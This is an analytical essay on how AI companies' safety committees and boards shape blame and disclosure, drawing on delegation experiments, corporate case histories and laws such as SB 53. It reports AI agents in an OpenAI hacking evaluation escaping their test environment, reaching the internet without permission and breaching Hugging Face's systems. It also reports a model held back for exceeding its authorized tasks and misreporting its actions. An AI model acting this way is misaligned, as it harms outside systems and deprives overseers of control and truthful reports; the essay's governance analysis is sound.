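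The example also assumes that the principal cares only about blame and that all of it can move to the committee. Executives may want to avoid hurting people whether or not anyone would hold them responsible. The company would also bear the repair costs and loss of customers after a failure, whoever took the blame. If such losses made up 40 of the 100 and blame made up the other 60, taking care would stop being worthwhile only after two-thirds of the blame had moved to the committee.

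The 69% reduction in the main Zurich experiment is just above that threshold, while the reductions Oexl and Coffman found are below even the original 40%. These percentages measure how harshly people punished players in small games, so they cannot show where a real company would fall. But they suggest that how much delegation reduces blame depends heavily on how much choice the committee has, or appears to have.

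### Does following a committee's advice lessen fault?

How much people blame a chief executive is separate from how much he deserves it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to look at each official separately, asking whether that person's acts or omissions contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion was a good excuse, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. The person at the top may have had no way of knowing what went wrong, and blaming the whole organization allows everyone in it to escape blame.

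A chief executive who releases a dangerous model after a safety committee has approved it still contributes to the harm it causes. The committee's approval can reduce his blame only by supporting an excuse, most naturally that he had good reason to believe the model was safe. This excuse is fairly strong if he chose competent members, gave them all the test results and made it easy for them to object. It is worthless if he hid a bad result from them or picked people he knew would agree with him. If the committee instead advised against the release and he went ahead, he deserves more blame than if he had never asked, because he can no longer claim that he did not know about the danger.

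If the person who set up the committee took care in seeking its advice, that care lessens his fault, whether or not the members share the blame. Suppose instead that he hid a bad result from a routine test, and the members should have noticed that the test was missing. They are at fault for not asking about it, but he is no less at fault for hiding it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick criticized the view that one person's responsibility reduces another's, saying it treats responsibility like a bucket from which less remains once someone has taken some. Several people can each deserve as much blame for the same harm as if they had acted alone. Compensation is different, because a victim who has lost a million dollars needs to recover it only once, and a court may have to decide how much each person pays.

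A large organization cannot function if its chief executive has to repeat every safety test, so he has to be able to rely on people who know more than he does. Delegation changes what he must do but doesn't remove any of his responsibility. Instead of checking the model himself, he has to make sure that the people checking it are competent, are free to object, and have the information they need. If he fails to do this, he is at fault, however badly the committee also performed.

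Whether or not the dictator delegated, total punishment stayed at about five points in Zurich and about $3.50 in Santa Barbara. This could mean that recipients treated responsibility like Nozick's bucket, as a fixed amount to be divided, but the rules may have produced part of this pattern. A recipient could take no more than seven points or dollars in all, and 29 of 71 recipients in Zurich took the full seven from a dictator who chose the unfair split directly. If the dictator had delegated instead, those recipients could not have punished the deputy as well without taking less from the dictator.

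Coffman's participants could punish only the first player, so they could not have spared him in order to punish someone else more. On average, they still punished him less when he had used an intermediary, even though the recipient had received nothing and the first player had made the same $10 either way. By Thompson's test, they had no reason to blame him less, because the intermediary changed neither what he knew nor what he could have done.

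## What have these committees done when a decision was contested?

Outsiders seldom see how a safety committee decides, unlike the participants in the delegation experiments. Most of what they know comes from resignations, leaks and court cases. The record since 2016 suggests that a company can overrule or close an advisory board with few consequences unless the board's members protest in public. Bodies with real power have rarely used it openly. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman, but it had to take him back within a week. Its members are also the only committee members who clearly drew more blame than the executives they were supposed to check.

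### Advisers whom the company could ignore

DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, appointed one of the first boards of this kind. In 2016, *New Scientist* revealed that the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, was sharing about 1.6 million people's records with DeepMind for an app that detects kidney injury. That July, DeepMind named nine unpaid reviewers for its health business, led by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. They had a budget and could question DeepMind's staff and publish their findings, but they had no power to stop anything.

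In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. She addressed the ruling to the hospitals because they were legally in charge of the records, but DeepMind also admitted to mistakes. The reviewers published their first report the same week. They had paid outside experts to test DeepMind's security, and they criticized its dealings with the public. In 2018 they pressed DeepMind to explain how it planned to make money from health care and how close it was to Google. That November, DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google and that the panel would close. The reviewers had identified the issue that mattered most to patients and had worried about this reorganization, but they could only write about their concerns.

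Four months later Google announced an outside council to advise the whole company on AI. Its eight members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. On 4 April 2019, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it. The council had never met or given any advice, and the criticism was about its membership.

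Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a much more active ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the company asked the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8–4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The plan was far broader than the trial the board had just rejected, and members had pleaded with the company not to announce it.

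Nine members resigned within days and published their reasons, including the result of the vote. Smith halted the project at about the same time. The critics blamed him and Axon, and because the vote was public, he could not suggest that the ethics board had approved. Axon later replaced the board with a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, the product that the original board had advised against. Axon had followed that advice for six years but was not obliged to keep following it.

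OpenAI's well-being council is a more recent example. OpenAI announced the council's eight members, mostly researchers on mental health and technology, in October 2025, when it was already facing a lawsuit from the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. While preparing the council, OpenAI had written that it would remain accountable for its own choices. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that ChatGPT would soon offer erotic content to verified adults.

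*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that council members objected to this plan because users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and children might get past the age check. OpenAI postponed the feature and put it on hold in March 2026. Employees and investors reportedly had doubts too, so it is hard to tell how much the council's advice contributed. Unlike Axon's former advisers, the council members did not publish their objections themselves. If OpenAI had released the feature and nobody had talked to a reporter, the public could easily have assumed the experts were content with it.

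### When Meta's board sent a decision back

Meta's Oversight Board, set up in 2020 to hear appeals about content on Facebook and Instagram, has more power than these advisers. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, but its recommendations on wider policy are not. In one case, the board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by one of the board's founding members, describes this case as evidence that binding rulings work. The writer acknowledges that Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for the board. The board now recruits its own members.

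In the board's best-known case, Facebook openly tried to hand over a decision. It suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then asked the board to rule. In May the board upheld the suspension but refused to decide how long it should last. It pointed out that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension and wrote that, by referring the case without a clear standard, "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities". It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

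None of the experiments on delegation let the deputy give the decision back. In the Trump case, the board returned the decision to Facebook, which had to make it publicly and take the criticism. The board could force this because it published its reasons. A committee that works in private can also refuse to decide for management, but nobody outside will know that it has.

The Oversight Board counts about three-quarters of its more than 300 policy recommendations to Meta as implemented. That is a respectable rate for advice the company may ignore. But the rate gives a request to explain a rule more clearly the same weight as a request to abandon one, and Meta can accept many small changes while keeping control of the important decisions.

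In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. Meta's Oversight Board had no vote on either change. In April the board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for not disclosing whether the company had first examined their effects on human rights. It recommended that Meta assess those effects, but the new rules stayed in force. Most of the criticism of the changes went to Zuckerberg, who had announced them himself in a video. The board could still correct Meta's treatment of individual posts, but only under the new rules.

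### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, needed approval from their joint Deployment Safety Board before releasing OpenAI's most capable models. The board's members came from the two companies, so it had little formal independence, but in principle it could stop a release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on users in India without that approval. According to *The Optimist* (2025), a book about Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, nobody told OpenAI's directors. One of the independent directors heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

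Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one of them.

The test in India became public in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to *The New York Times*. Microsoft initially disputed his account. There is no sign that the test hurt anyone, or that anyone at either company faced consequences for it. Requiring approval does little if a company can skip it without anyone noticing. It was the job of OpenAI's directors to ask why this had happened, and they found out about the test by chance.

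### The directors who dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more direct power because it controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. It also had no duty to increase investors' profits. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples.

TIME reported that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, who held valuable equity in the company, campaigned for his return. He was reinstated five days after his dismissal. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss him, stayed and now sits on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

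Toner explained the dismissal more fully in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board and had several times described the company's safety processes inaccurately. By then OpenAI had published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not over product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders could not check whether the firm had examined the incidents Toner described.

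The directors took most of the blame at the time, and some of it was fair. They had removed the head of a company worth more than $80 billion without a public explanation that its employees, investors or customers could judge. Without one, the argument was about whether the directors were competent, and even people who worried about safety had little reason to take their side. If the directors had described the test in India or the missing approvals that weekend, they might still have lost, but Altman would have had to answer specific questions.

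Employees and investors had no legal power to reverse the dismissal, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave and saying that they might join Microsoft. The SSC's power to halt a release will likewise be much harder to use if staff think its members are wrong and the members cannot publicly explain why they are right.

### Anthropic's trust and the policy it was consulted on

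That weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported that Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, assured them it could not. In the following years, the LTBT's visible work was choosing directors, and it was slow to use its full power to choose them.

The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. TIME, which had reviewed Anthropic's incorporation documents, reported that the trust would be able to fill a second of the five board seats in July and a third in November. But Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined only in May 2025, and the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, almost a year and a half after they could have. The trustees may have been waiting for suitable people. The trust also had a vacancy among its own trustees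 when it elected Kreps, because Paul Christiano had left before joining the US government in 2024.

Because of the delay, the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release a model until it had adequate safeguards, but the new version largely dropped that commitment. Just Security called this a quiet gutting of the policy's central safeguard and quoted Anthropic's chief scientist as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

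This argument has some merit, because the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and less careful ones continue. But competition was also the reason to make a binding promise, since a company doesn't need a promise to stay cautious when caution puts it at no disadvantage. The opinion of a body with no financial stake in the company would be especially valuable on a change like this.

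Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic's board had to consult the trust before approving changes. No public source appears to record what the trustees advised or whether any of them objected, so they may have supported the new policy, or opposed it and lost. When Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left the trust a month before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) published statements in which both praised the company's commitment to its mission. Critics of the new policy hardly mentioned the trust and addressed their complaints to Anthropic, whose executives defended the change.

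### The SSC after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's SSC faced its hardest test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and on how they slowed research. It planned to discuss its findings with the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group after the review. These statements are the best public evidence of the committee's role in the events of that summer. They show that it received information, but not whether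 it asked for anything, disagreed with anyone or changed what the company did.

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its own mistakes a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It said an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the team's finding was, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs should have prompted a faster response and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart.

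The post doesn't mention the SSC, so it leaves open whether the committee can now stop a run itself. The SSC may not have had a chance to prevent the breach. It depends largely on briefings from the company's leaders, and if the leaders handling the problem had missed the warning, the committee probably had too. A power to halt releases would also have helped little, because the harm came from an internal test of a model OpenAI never meant to release. The California memorandum gives the SSC oversight of development as well as deployment, but the committee would have had to know something was wrong to act on it.

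OpenAI then announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Altman explaining that the company had always promised to act if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further delays to Astra, a longer hold on the largest training run and the decision to restart that run on 28 August. It attributes all of these decisions to the company and, again, does not mention the SSC.

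In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had fallen short on staying within its authorized tasks and on telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Neither report mentions the committee.

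This does not necessarily mean that the SSC was idle. Executives and researchers may have decided to hold the model back before the committee had anything to object to, which would be a good sign. The committee may also have said privately that it would not accept the release. In that case, it had a large effect that outsiders cannot see, and the company received the credit for the caution.

### What is known about the SSC's decisions

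A year earlier, Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, had already declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In the interview, carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he confirmed that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had taken certain precautions. He also said that the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

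Kolter's later testimony about two formal requests for a delay is the most direct evidence that the committee has used its influence, and it shows that the SSC has not simply approved everything put before it. But a request is weaker than the power to require a halt described in the California memorandum. An executive who grants a request may believe that he made the decision himself, and it is unclear who would have prevailed if OpenAI had refused. No public source appears to document what the committee advised, or whether it voted, on the pauses of 2026, the launch of Astra or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

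Just Security cites the SSC as an example of the limits of accountability behind closed doors. It notes that the committee's decisions are not public and that its existence did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. The second point is weaker than the first, since the committee may have examined the features and found them acceptable. But without a published decision, critics cannot tell whether the SSC considered and rejected their objections or never discussed the subject.

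Confidentiality can be justified because a published account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals, and executives might tell the committee less if they expected it to become public. Once a model has been on sale for a year, neither reason clearly applies to disclosing only that the committee asked for a delay. Kolter's testimony revealed the number of requests without any apparent harm.

The Associated Press article on Kolter also quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that has often criticized OpenAI. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", depending on whether the committee could hire staff and play a robust role. He thought OpenAI's commitments might matter a great deal or might exist only on paper. A year later, Not For Private Gain still reported no evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

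If the SSC has no staff of its own, it depends even more on the employees who test models. In August 2026, a dispute arose over how OpenAI had organized those employees. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

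Both sides describe an arrangement in which senior people in different areas are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team had a complete view of the risks any longer. If Jain has that view, as OpenAI's reply implies, the SSC can still get a complete account from one person, but that person is an executive whose work the committee is meant to check. If nobody has it, the committee's part-time members have to piece it together themselves.

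Outside investigators have so far told the public more than the committee has. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, published their own report on the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company. Unlike the SSC, they cannot halt a release, but they can give outsiders something specific to ask about.

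### Where the blame fell in 2026

There is almost no evidence that any of the criticism after the Hugging Face breach went to Kolter and his colleagues on the SSC, and a little evidence that OpenAI's executives could deflect questions by pointing to the committee. Either would be expected if the committee had protected the executives from blame.

In July, other AI executives and journalists pressed OpenAI for details of the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with oversight from the SSC and would publish a report afterward. At a press event the day before, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had avoided questions because the investigation was still under way. Citing the committee made the review sound more independent and gave OpenAI a reason to wait. But it seems to have delayed disclosure by only a few weeks,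 and OpenAI did publish the promised report.

The senators who took up the case in September ignored the committee. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter to Altman. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that he asked 16 questions and accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing its tests after it had detected agents misbehaving. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, says Hawley was targeting the decisions of OpenAI's leadership. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also wrote to Altman. So did his colleague Chris Van Hollen, who wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information about OpenAI's models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. In the reply Scripps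 News quotes, OpenAI mentioned its investigation and published report but not the SSC.

Critics who had worked at OpenAI blamed more than Altman, but not the safety committee. David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency there for more than three years, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's safety culture was broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he complained that OpenAI fixed problems only after they appeared, with much less redundancy than nuclear engineers or airlines would accept. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, blamed the two companies for caring more about beating each other than about safety. Blaming a culture or competition between companies can shield individuals from responsibility by spreading the fault among everyone involved. This is Thompson's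 problem of many hands, which would exist without any safety committee.

A letter to Altman is only weak evidence that senators hold him personally responsible, because the chief executive is the natural person to ask for a company's documents. It is also impossible to know how much harsher the criticism would have been if OpenAI had no SSC. Coffman's experiment suggests that Altman could have benefited from the committee even if none of the blame shifted to it. The record does suggest that less blame shifted to the committee than to the deputy in Zurich.

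The earlier cases help explain why that did not happen.

| Case | What the body is known to have done | What the company did | Who drew most of the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2018 | Asked DeepMind to clarify its ties to Google | Moved the app's team to Google and closed the panel | DeepMind and Google |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Voted against a drone trial; nine members resigned | Announced a broader plan, then halted it | Axon's chief executive |
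| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Dismissed Altman | Reinstated him after a revolt by staff and investors | The directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board, 2025 | Criticized new rules after Meta had announced them | Kept the rules | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| Anthropic's LTBT, February 2026 | Nothing on the public record | Dropped a central safety commitment | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's SSC, July to September 2026 | Received briefings and oversaw a review | Paused training and held back a model | OpenAI and Altman |

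Members drew more criticism than the executives only when they had visibly made the decision themselves. This fits Oexl and Grossman's finding about intermediaries who make a visible choice. The SSC made no visible decisions in 2026. It had not publicly approved the test that led to the breach, and the decisions to slow down came from Altman, Jain or the company as a whole.

Keeping the SSC's decisions secret therefore seems to have protected its members more than it protected Altman. Executives could not easily blame the committee for a decision that nobody knew it had made, but they could take credit for caution it may have demanded. The members did not have to explain why they had let OpenAI restart its largest training run in August, or say whether anyone had consulted them.

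## What must companies disclose about their committees?

OpenAI's silence about what the SSC advised in 2026 was probably lawful. The main disclosure rules for AI developers do not require a company to publish its safety committee's advice on a release, or to reveal that executives went against it. To judge such a decision, an outsider would need to know whether a committee exists, who sits on it, what it advised, whether the company overruled it, and why. Most of the rules partly cover the committee's existence and membership and leave out the rest. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public."

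### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

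AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. One is the company's "internal governance practices", and another is how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. A company could describe its safety committee under either heading. But the law never mentions such committees or requires companies to name their members, so a company could instead describe only its executives' duties.

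When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the framework promises that a committee will review every release, the company should therefore confirm in the report that the review took place. It could probably do so in one sentence and leave out any request the committee made for more tests.

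A promise about a committee has legal force under SB 53 only if the company puts it in its framework. If the company then breaks the promise, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's memorandum with California includes the SSC's power to halt a release, but as of September 2026 the company's Preparedness Framework did not. If OpenAI had released a model against the committee's orders that month, it would have broken the memorandum but perhaps not the framework. Companies that want to limit their legal risk therefore have a reason to leave their committees' powers out of their frameworks or describe them vaguely.

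Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It would have to explain why it had removed a committee's right to review releases from the framework, but not why it had ignored the committee on a particular model.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A chief executive who knew that the safety committee had objected to a model would probably break this rule by announcing that the committee had approved it, but could avoid doing so by not mentioning the committee.

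Incident reports are unlikely to provide the missing information about committees. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The report covers what happened, when, why it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to identify who approved the activity that went wrong. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law, although from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without the companies' names.

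The Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable as a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether their behaviour met that definition.

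Employees might reveal information that a company does not disclose. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. It is less clear whether the law protects an employee who reports directly to an outside safety committee. Anthropic's trustees, for example, are not its employees or, in the ordinary sense, anyone's managers. The same doubt applies to reports made to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board but have no vote at the company. Other California whistleblower laws might protect employees who report to an outside committee.

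Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. Members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee would receive the reports because they are directors. The law does not require Anthropic to send the reports to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

### New York, Illinois and the EU

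New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. As under SB 53, developers will publish frameworks, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises them to review at least once a year. The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, shorter than California's. None of these provisions requires a company to publish a committee's advice.

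New York may still go further, because the RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the office can make rules. The office could perhaps use that power to ask for more detail about governance, and a financial regulator would have plenty of experience with board committees. Companies would no doubt dispute the extent of the office's authority.

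Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which could cover material that a company would never publish. An auditor checking whether a developer had followed its framework might read the safety committee's minutes and compare them with what the company did. The public would benefit only if the auditor examined the committee's work and could report a disagreement. An audit that only confirmed the committee had met on schedule would reveal very little.

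The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety committee. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for example to a board committee or an independent council. They describe this arrangement in a framework they give to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

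Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' input informed the decision. This improves on SB 53 because an official who reads the report has a reason to ask about the decision itself, including what a safety committee recommended and why the company disagreed. The public gets less, since signatories publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive information.

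### What a listed company must reveal

Since its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic has also had to follow US disclosure rules for listed companies. These securities rules require a company to identify the members of its audit, pay and nominating committees, describe how its board oversees risk, and name any board committee responsible for cybersecurity. No equivalent rule covers AI safety, although a company might have to mention a safety committee when it describes the board's oversight of risk. Anthropic did name the members of its safety and risk committee in its filing.

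The most useful rule for outsiders applies when a director leaves. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. If Chris Liddell resigned from Anthropic's board because executives had released a model against his committee's advice, the public would learn of the dispute within a week.

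Under this rule, a director can make a dissent public by resigning, but the committee then loses the member who was most willing to object. The rule probably would not apply to a director who gave up only the committee seat, or who lost the argument and stayed. It probably would not apply to the LTBT's trustees either, because they are not directors. Axon is a listed company, but the rule did not cover the nine members of its ethics board who quit in 2022, because they were outside advisers and not directors.

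### A board committee by presidential accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that commits each company to have a board committee for AI safety. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An "independent committee of the board of directors" is to receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

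The accord gives the committee better sources of information than many safety committees have had, because it would hear from outsiders as well as management. But none of the four commitments includes publishing the committee's advice or its members' names. The quoted text also does not define "independent", so a committee without executives might qualify even if a controlling shareholder had chosen every member.

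OpenAI's position is awkward because its SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. OpenAI could present the SSC as the committee it promised or create another at the company. A second committee might catch something the SSC had missed, but it would also make it easier for everyone involved to shift blame.

The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to a White House statement of 3 December carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same day they are to announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. This timetable will make some of the controls public, but a company could meet every date without revealing what its committee thought of those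 controls.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* emphasizes that the agreement is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The institute also complains that nobody has defined "robust" controls or said which sanctions the government could impose. An agency could prove that a company had no committee much more easily than it could prove that an existing committee was not independent, especially if nobody outside could see the committee's work.

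The accord also leaves out important companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

| Rule | Existence and members | Advice | Overruling | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Only if the company includes the committee when describing its governance; no names required | Not required | Not required, but the company may not mislead the public about it | Only for changes to the framework |
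| EU code of practice | The AI Office learns who oversees risk | The AI Office could ask | The AI Office learns how the company reached its decision | The company explains its decision to the AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| US securities rules | Names for audit, pay and nominating committees; no specific rule for AI safety | Not required | Only if a director leaves the board over it | A description of the disagreement that made the director leave |
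| White House accord | The company must designate a committee; no names required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### What the published frameworks reveal

SB 53 relies heavily on what companies choose to put in their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) graded 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn largely from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the results for consistency between companies. A statement that a company "may" do something scored lower than a firm promise.

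Overall scores were low. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and the median was 18%. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, the Emirati company G42 38% and OpenAI 35%, with a median of 20%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They calculated that a company copying the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting provisions already in use.

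Only three frameworks gave the board a substantial part in overseeing risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on this criterion and Anthropic 25%, while the other nine companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI's framework lets the SSC review decisions and demand information from the company's leaders, and lets the board reverse a decision. Anthropic's framework described the board's role but no dedicated risk committee. For oversight from outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% because of the LTBT, and ten companies scored zero.

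Anthropic's framework also disclosed that, before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards, the company was to send the trustees its decision, the report on those safeguards, and any feedback from staff and outsiders. The trustees would therefore have known about objections in time to raise them with the directors. The trust's founding documents do not make this arrangement obvious. The researchers graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so these scores do not reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

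OpenAI's framework comes closest to a promise to publish reasons. For major releases, the company commits to publishing the scope of its testing and "our reasoning for the deployment decision". The company would be giving its own reasons, so it could explain a release without mentioning that the SSC had asked for a delay. None of the study's governance criteria covers whether a company will publish its committee's advice or disclose that it overruled the committee, so OpenAI could score 90% for board oversight while keeping the SSC's decisions secret.

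Stelling and colleagues did look for a similar commitment to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and publish them without interference, and every company scored zero. Companies may allow this in practice, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face breach. But if an evaluator's findings embarrass a company, nothing in the company's framework commits it to allowing publication.

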